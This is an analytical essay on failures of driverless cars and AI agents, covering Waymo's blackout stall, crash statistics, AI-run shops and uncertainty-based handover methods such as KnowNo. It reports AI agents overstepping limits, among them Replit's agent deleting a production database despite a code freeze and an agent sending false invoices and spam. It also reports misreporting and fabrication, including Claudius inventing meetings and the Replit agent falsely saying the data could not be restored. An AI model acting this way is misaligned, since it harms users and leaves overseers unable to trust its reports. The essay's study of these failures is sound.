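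The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could generally recognise one and proceed. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees the service, that the cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

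A queue can grow this suddenly because it stays short until cars send requests faster than the staff can answer them. Suppose ten workers each need one minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. At nine requests a minute, a car usually gets a prompt reply. At fifteen, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes, even though the workers are as quick as before and each request is reasonable.

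Some of the waiting robotaxis also blocked others, as law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of the hearing. That account seems to confuse stoppages with cars, since one car can stop many times and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city.

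The overload also affected emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during at least one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve 63 cars by hand and that one ambulance was 40 minutes late. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction but withheld its stoppage figures from a January conference with the regulator, calling them trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

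The cars detected the dark traffic signals, usually interpreted them correctly and chose a cautious action. The failure came at the handover, the last of the four questions, because nobody was free to answer the cars' requests for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He is mostly right, but the software determined how often the cars asked for help and where they waited for it.

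Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from a situation that isn't always simple, because police officers directed traffic at some of the dark intersections, where the four-way-stop rule is wrong. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over police-directed intersections after a collision in which its car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

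### When every car has the same problem

A fleet's average failure rate doesn't show whether its cars fail one at a time or all at once. Let N be the number of cars and p the chance that a given car gets stuck in a given hour. The average number of stuck cars is Np in either case. Its variance depends on the correlation ρ between any two cars:

variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 500 cars and a p of 0.1%, an average of half a car gets stuck per hour. If the cars fail independently (ρ = 0), more than five get stuck in the same hour only about once in eight years, so a handful of remote workers could cope. If they always fail together (ρ = 1), all 500 get stuck in one hour out of 1,000, or about once every six weeks, and none get stuck in the other 999. In a fleet this large, even a ρ of 0.01 makes the variance six times what it would be with independent failures.

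During the San Francisco power cut, many driverless cars needed help with dark traffic signals within the same hour, and they relied on the same group of people for it. Human drivers also face dark signals all at once in an outage, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself. But each human driver decides separately, without waiting for a reply.

Shared software can cause the same trouble even when nothing unusual happens in the city. In April 2026 more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan because of a system malfunction, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In Phoenix, two Waymo cars separately hit the same badly towed vehicle, which led to a recall in 2024. A second human driver might well have avoided it, but the second Waymo had the same flaw as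 the first. Shared software also allows a single correction to reach every car, as it did with the school buses.

### Collisions with pedestrians

In two older collisions, the car detected a person but responded wrongly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

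1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away.
2. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
3. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It therefore failed to work out that she was steadily walking towards the car's lane.
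4. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back for one second before acting on such an emergency, to prevent needless hard braking.
5. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone.

At 43 mph a car covers about 19 metres a second and, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop. Braking two seconds before the impact would therefore have stopped it in time. Hard braking 1.2 seconds before the impact could in principle have slowed the car to about 15 mph, but it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. The software's first serious fault was misinterpretation, and the one-second delay then used up most of the time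 left to correct it.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. According to the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side. Pulling out of traffic is often the right response to a minor side impact.

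The report's engineering analysis, by the consultancy Exponent, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. As with the school buses, a usually considerate manoeuvre was dangerous because the car had misread the situation. The car also pulled over automatically, without anyone first looking at its camera images.

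In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. If it wasn't, good detection would be only a partial defence, because a careful driver would have slowed down before any child came into view.

### How often driverless cars crash

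The best published figures on crash rates concern Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared human drivers' crash rates with those of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study was peer-reviewed, but its authors worked for Waymo. They based the human rate on crashes in the same areas, because a national average would include a lot of rural and freeway driving.

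In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two liability claims for injuries, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Claims data avoid differences in what people report to the police, but they leave out crashes for which nobody claimed against Waymo. The table's interval for the claims is a simple calculation that treats the expected 26 as exact.

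| Measure | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 56.7 million | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Liability claims for injuries | 25.3 million | 92% | about 72% to 99% |

The intervals are wide because the cars had so few serious crashes. A fleet could have two claims over this distance by chance, whether its average was seven or well under one. Even so, both intervals include only reductions in crashes. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Waymo has since claimed, based on 170 million miles, to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That corresponds to a reduction of about 92%, though the newspaper gives no interval.

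Much less is known about deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

The comparison may overstate Waymo's safety advantage, because its cars stay off the road in storms while people keep driving. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap. If 2% of human driving took place in storms and was five times as dangerous as the rest, excluding it would lower the human crash rate by only about 7%. Waymo's results apply to the roads and software versions in the studies, and might not hold on freeways or in a snowy city.

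They can't be extended to other companies either. Tesla has long published the distance driven per crash in cars that use its driver-assistance software, but a person supervises those cars. If the driver grabs the wheel in time, the software's mistake doesn't appear in the figures. They measure how safe the software and the driver are together, on a different mix of roads, so they can't show whether the software alone would be safer than a person.

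### Fewer crashes and new kinds of failure

A driverless car can have fewer crashes than people and still crash in ways that people rarely would. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, many because they were drunk, tired or distracted. If software prevented 90 of these but caused five new ones, the total would be 15, or 85% lower. Someone who saw only the five new crashes might reasonably conclude that the software was incompetent, since an ordinary driver would have avoided them. The software would still have fewer crashes overall, but that wouldn't make the five acceptable if the company could fix their cause.

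Blocking an ambulance, like passing a school bus, doesn't raise a crash rate, even if the delay harms the patient. Waymo stopped using freeways in November 2026 after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from them for entering construction zones. Waymo said that the events behind its recall over closed freeway lanes had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not change its injury rate.

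Incident lists, like the counts of school-bus violations, don't show how often failures happen per mile driven. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes, but the reports don't include the total distance each fleet has driven. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies driverless cars to Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. That would be 80 crashes per million miles if Avride's cars had covered 200,000 miles, but only eight if they had covered two million. The count also doesn't show how serious the crashes were, and comparing it with police figures for human drivers would be unfair, since people often don't report a scraped bumper.

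Incident counts also rise as fleets grow. Waymo had just over 2,000 cars in September 2025 and 3,791 by its recall the following spring. If each car had driven as far and as safely as before, incidents would still have risen by nearly 90%. The size of a recall is also a poor measure of danger. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars because they shared the same software, but its recall report describes only one that drove into a flood.

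## Software and shop-running agents in real use

US regulators require companies to report driverless car crashes, but there is no comparable system for ordinary mistakes by software agents. Most of the evidence comes from companies that chose to publish their own trials and from customers who complained. One of the fullest accounts is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025.

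### The first month of the office shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated test Vending-Bench. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, chat with customers on the messaging service Slack and email Andon Labs to ask for restocking. It also had note-taking tools, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

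Claudius found suppliers of unusual products quickly and refused requests for harmful ones, but its commercial judgment was poor. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold many at a loss. It charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from a neighboring fridge, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

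Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. At 25% off, an item loses money unless its list price is at least a third above its cost. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius may have lost track of the plan, or customers may have talked it into giving discounts again. Anthropic reports that memory was a serious problem and suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. The report doesn't show what was in Claudius's context when it issued the next discount, which would help to decide between these explanations. Selling below cost is easier to explain as poor system design, since the agent had no convenient way to see what it had paid for each item.

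Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

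When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then described in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which security had explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke. Afterwards, the agent stopped claiming to be a person.

Self-conditioning could explain why one invention led to another, because each false claim stayed in the text the model was continuing. But Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. It treats the case as a sign of how unpredictable models are in long contexts, though there was no shorter run for comparison. The set-up also gave the agent some false information, such as that it was using email when it was using Slack. It is therefore unclear whether the length of the run caused the episode.

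### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second-phase report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much better business. The shop rarely had weeks with a negative profit margin anymore, and it had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Anthropic had replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5. The new tools included a customer database, a web browser, reminders, payment links for collecting money before an order, and an inventory that always showed the purchase price. In the prompts, Anthropic also required Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer, which it counts among the most effective changes. Claudius's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

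A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour used the same underlying model as Claudius, so it shared many of the same weaknesses. The two agents spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

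Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Some of it may also have come from easier conditions, because by the later months the employees who shopped there had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

Unusual requests still caused trouble. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered another employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Many adults wouldn't know about the onion law, but in both cases the agents missed implicit constraints.

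The agents' limited permissions kept these mistakes from doing much harm. Claudius had no access to a payment system and had to check with a person before every purchase. People also had to rescue it from some dealings with customers, so the improved results came from an agent with human help.

### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. The founders wanted to find out what the agent could and couldn't handle, not to make money from retail, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

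KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that in the first two weeks Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue was about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for using its model. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives the balance as $61,200. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes Luna as "down $62,000", but that is probably the amount left, not the amount lost.

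These figures are incomplete, and they suggest that the shop lost more than the fall in its balance. If the balance fell by $38,800 while $20,000 came in, $58,800 left Luna's account. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI costs total $57,500, which would leave $1,300 for everything else. But Luna spent around $15,000 on stock in the first weeks alone, according to Good Morning America, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately.

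Luna set some strange prices, such as $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Specific mistakes like these are better evidence of its weaknesses than its losses are, because a new shop with high rent might also lose money under a human manager, and nobody ran a similar shop for comparison.

One worker at a shop managed by an AI agent, Luna, was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for the policy and then judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

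The policy was still in storage but Luna failed to retrieve it, which supports the explanation that the length of the run caused the failure. But Luna was also extremely lenient. It approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff, according to Entrepreneur. It might not have enforced the policy even if it had retrieved it. Andon Labs' question about the worker's suitability may also have prompted the dismissal as much as the policy did. The lab deliberately let Luna's mistakes continue to see what it would do, according to Ynetnews.

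Luna also offered to send an employee money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius, running on a much older model, had made nearly the same mistake a year earlier.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by a Gemini agent called Mona with a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating, but then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

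The tomatoes are the clearest example of a missed implicit constraint. The eggs are a less clear example, because Mona's records may not have shown what equipment the kitchen had, which anyone standing in it would have noticed.

Other orders may have had a different cause. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, and Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed its limited context. She told the Associated Press that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of that context (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). But Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Either forgetting or a failure to plan ahead could explain those orders. Showing the agent a list of recent orders before each purchase would help tell which, and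 would be sensible for a shop in any case.

The café took in more than $5,700 in roughly its first three weeks, or nearly $300 a day. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The early customers may have come for the novelty, so the decline doesn't show that Mona got worse at running the café.

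### Seven agents with $300 each

A less supervised trial had worse results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the company gave each of seven models a computer and $300, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them to work for 72 hours. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on computation.

The agent that used Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to the payment service Stripe and invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another agent, using Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle for more than half the time because they had set their software to wait, in one case for more than 40 hours in a row.

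Any honest person would assume they should bill people only for work they had done. The instruction didn't include this rule, so the false invoices look like a failure to recognise an implicit constraint. But the agent may have been able to recognise the constraint and still given more weight to its assigned goal. Changing one condition, as CORE-100 does, would help distinguish these explanations, for example by repeating the trial with an explicit ban on false invoices.

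Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Whatever the reason for them, software that required a signed order before each invoice would have stopped them from going out. The lack of revenue is weaker evidence of incompetence, because a person with $300 and no customers might also earn nothing in three days.

### The deletion of a production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain language. He had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes, but this did not remove the agent's permission to make them. Lemkin then reported on X that the agent had deleted his live production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

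The agent told him that it couldn't restore the data. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function.

The agent broke an explicit instruction rather than missing an implicit constraint. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent kept its access to the production database. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit was automatically separating development and production databases and working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

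Even an agent that nearly always obeys a freeze on changes will probably break it if given enough chances. But if its account has no permission to delete production data, it can't delete that data even when it ignores the freeze.

There is strong evidence that poor system design let the mistake do so much damage, but much less evidence about why the agent ran the command. Lemkin had been working with it for more than a week, so the instruction might have lost its influence in a long context. The agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results, but this is weak evidence, because a language model produces such an explanation afterwards and may have no access to the real cause. The empty results may also have been an unfamiliar situation for the agent. Repeating the session from a saved point, with and without the earlier conversation, would help separate these possibilities.

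### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents can also succeed at long tasks. In July 2026, coding agents finished translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. An engineer working ten hours a day would have had to read about 81 lines a minute just to see all the original code once. They can't have checked every line carefully, so most of the checking had to be automatic.

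A port is well suited to this because the old program already defines the right behaviour. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests can check both the old version and the new one. If a test passes in the old version and fails in the new one, the agent learns that its translation is wrong and roughly where to look. Rust's compiler gives feedback even earlier. It rejects code with mismatched types and many kinds of unsafe memory use, and its error messages point to the lines concerned.

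Suppose an agent is porting a program with 1,000 parts and translates each part correctly 95% of the time. It has practically no chance of getting them all right in one pass. But if tests reveal every faulty part, the agent only has to redo about 50 of them, then two or three of those, and it finishes after about 1,053 attempts at individual parts. Such feedback stops an early mistake from spoiling everything that follows.

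The old code and tests also record many conditions that a request would leave out, though the tests can miss faults in behaviour they don't cover, such as a slow memory leak. By contrast, no test could have shown Luna whether a candle would sell, and some of its bad decisions show up in the shop's balance only weeks later. The port is good evidence that a task's length alone doesn't make agents fail, but not that they could have designed Bun or worked as well without an expert supervising them.

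### Which runs become public

The public heard about both the port and the deletion because they were unusual. Lemkin had a large audience, and a deleted database makes a good story. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, has owned Bun since December 2025 and had an interest in publicising a success. If the port had failed after 11 days, people outside the company might never have heard about it.

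This kind of selection can make agents look worse or better than they are. Suppose companies run agents on 10,000 tasks and get these results.

| Outcome | Tasks | Share made public | Public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine success | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Error that nobody notices | 900 | 0% | 0 |
| Vivid failure | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Failures make up 69% of the public accounts, although only 10% of the tasks went wrong. But dividing the 20 known failures by the 10,000 tasks would give an error rate of 0.2%, far below the true 10%. As with driverless fleets, the number of known failures can also rise just because people use agents more.

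Accounts of the shops are also a poor guide to how often agents fail. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). News coverage focused on oddities such as the tungsten cubes and the blue blazer, and few of the other sales were reported. Many of the customers were also trying to trick the agent. Wall Street Journal journalists, who tested Claudius at Anthropic's invitation, talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Such attempts are useful for finding weaknesses but don't show how often ordinary customers would expose them.

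Errors can go unnoticed even in a published account. Anthropic reprints a message in which Seymour Cash reports revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and puts the remaining gap at $12,287.25, when it is actually $12,350.80. Anthropic quotes the message for its dramatic tone and doesn't mention the error.

Agents' own reports don't supply the missing information. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name on its thirteenth day, describes growing revenue and new relationships with local artists, months before the shop's losses were clear. Bottleneck Labs at least gives totals for all seven of its agents, including those that were mostly inactive. To estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, companies would have to draw a random sample of runs and have people check each one, including those that appeared to succeed.

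## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and handing over

Checking a sample of finished runs finds mistakes only after they have happened. A system that could tell when it was likely to be wrong could stop or ask for help before it acted. For example, a robot that has only handled cups with handles might call its owner when it comes across a tea bowl. To do this, it needs a measure of how unfamiliar the bowl is and something safe to do while it waits.

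### Distance from the training data

Before a neural network chooses an action, it turns the camera image into a list of numbers called features. One kind of detector measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images:

1. An engineer runs the training images through the network and records their features.
2. A program calculates the average features, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
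3. For a new image with features z, the program calculates the Mahalanobis distance, D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).
4. If D is above a threshold, the robot stops or asks for help.

Suppose there are two features, which vary independently. In training, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A tea bowl has feature values of 13 and 6, so it is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on the first and 4 on the second. Its distance is √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.3. A large mug with feature values of 13 and 4.5 has a distance of about 1.8.

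Any threshold trades false alarms against misses. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 cups, 50 of them unlike any in training. The false-alarm counts in the table are based on the assumption that the features of familiar cups follow a normal distribution, while the miss counts are invented. Each false alarm takes a minute of the owner's time.

| Threshold | False alarms | Unfamiliar cups missed | Total cost if a miss costs 10 minutes | Total cost if a miss costs an hour |
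|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129 | 5 | 179 minutes | 429 minutes |
| 2.5 | 42 | 10 | 142 minutes | 642 minutes |
| 3 | 11 | 20 | 211 minutes | 1,211 minutes |

The middle threshold is best if a miss means ten minutes of sweeping up, but the lowest is best if a miss means an hour's work. An engineer can measure false alarms in advance on held-out familiar images. Misses are harder to estimate because they depend on objects that nobody has collected yet.

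### Disagreement among several models

Another detector compares the answers of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks estimate how wide the gripper should open. For a mug, their estimates are 8.0, 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.0 cm, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 cm. For the tea bowl, their estimates are 6, 9, 12, 8 and 15 cm, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 cm. A robot that asks for help whenever the standard deviation is above 1 cm would pick up the mug and ask about the bowl.

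Agreement among the networks is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all have learned the same misleading cue, such as whether a cup is on the shelf.

Both detectors can also miss a change that leaves the input looking the same. With the heavier-based mugs, for example, the images are familiar and the networks predict the same grip, but that grip is wrong. False alarms are also common. A new tablecloth may make every image look unfamiliar even though the right movements haven't changed.

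### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A request can also be familiar but ambiguous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system built for such cases. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would work badly because longer sentences tend to be less probable.

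These probabilities may be far too high or too low, so KnowNo adjusts for this with conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from past cases. Suppose engineers have nine past cases and want the right action to survive the threshold at least 80% of the time:

1. They look up the probability that the model gave to the right action in each case. In order, these are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
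2. They set the threshold at the second-lowest value, 30%.
3. In a new case, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 30%.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the model assigns a probability of 50% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal bowl, both remain options and the robot asks which one. If the probabilities are 85% and 10%, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

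The method discards the right action only if the model gives it less than 30%. The new case would then have the lowest or second-lowest value of the ten cases. If all ten come independently from the same source, the new case is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance of this is at most two in ten. In general, for a chosen error rate ε,

P(the right action is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

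The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities leave more options open, so the system asks for help more often. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of past cases, and an unlucky set could give a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that, with 99% probability, the guarantee holds for the particular set they drew.

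In a ten-step task, if a robot keeps the right action among its options 95% of the time at each step, independently, it does so at every step only 60% of the time. Its earlier choices also affect what it meets later, so the steps aren't independent samples from one distribution. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one case and scores it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability.

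### What the guarantee cost in questions

Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, some of which the robot had not been told. They aimed for 75% success and ran 50 trials per method. Simple Set, the comparison method, adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's planning accuracy.

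| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the success rate, but it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. Many of these questions were unavoidable, because the robot could not have deduced preferences it had never been given. The number of questions in an ordinary home would depend on how often people's requests are this incomplete.

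The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it holds only if the person answers correctly. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. KnowNo also relies on an accurate description of the scene. If the robot's vision software lists the metal bowl as plastic, the threshold does not protect against the resulting mistake.

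### When new cases differ from past ones

The argument about the order of the ten cases fails if the new case comes from somewhere else. Suppose the threshold discards the right action in 5% of plainly worded requests and 50% of requests in slang. If 10% of the past requests were in slang, the overall rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target. In a home where 60% are in slang, the rate is 32%, and the method gives the owner no warning. Even in the original home, anyone who always speaks in slang faces a 50% error rate, despite the 9.5% average.

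Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the past cases in the user's own home. Labelling 400 of them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which is a lot of work for a new robot owner. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the language model for use with this method, still assumes that past and new tasks come from the same source.

One of several ways to relax the assumption is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions. In the example, each request in slang then counts as six cases and each plain one as less than half a case. This method needs enough slang among the past cases, and it fails if the same words now call for a different action. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts conformal prediction to language models that face a new subject area.

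Engineers can also allow for any change up to a stated size. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the old and new conditions, the error rate can rise by at most 5 points. Engineers who want at most 10% errors can then set the threshold for 5%, though the robot will ask more questions. This would be useless in the slang example, where the shift is 50 points. The general approach is called robust conformal prediction. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use it in *When Environments Shift* to plan safely in changed environments. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies a robust version to settings where others react to the robot, so a new policy can change the conditions.

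The threshold can also change during use. Adaptive methods update the error rate they aim for, α, after every case:

new α = α + γ(ε − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the method discarded the right action and 0 if it kept it. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the robot keep more options, and each success raises it by 0.1. These changes cancel out at one miss for every nine successes, whatever the conditions. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the robot may make many mistakes just after a move. Somebody also has to tell it what the right action was, even when it didn't ask. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines continual adaptation of this general kind with abstention, in which a language model declines to decide.

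### Whether language-model agents know when to stop

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it is sure. Ren and colleagues tried this in a simulated tabletop task, and it worked reasonably well at some success rates, but the user could not choose the rate. Asking the model to list all the plausible options worked worst of the methods that asked for help. The team also ran the model with 20 different prompts and counted its answers. In some cases none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so no threshold on the counts could have picked it out.

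In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer agents rated a success above a failure only 54% to 75% of the time. If the ratings of successes and failures follow normal curves with the same spread, an owner who wants to catch 80% of failures must also stop 46% of the best agent's successes and 76% of the worst agent's. If the best agent succeeds on 70 out of 100 tasks, the owner would have to check 56 of the 100 and would still miss six failures.

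These agents gave their ratings after finishing, so the figures don't show whether they would have stopped before a harmful step. Even an agent that notices a problem may not stop, as Wu and colleagues found with their impossible tasks.

### Safe stops and narrower limits

A system that stops needs a safe place to stop. According to the NTSB, Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, meaning they should be able to manage failures and stop safely without human help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, makes a similar claim in its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote helpers.

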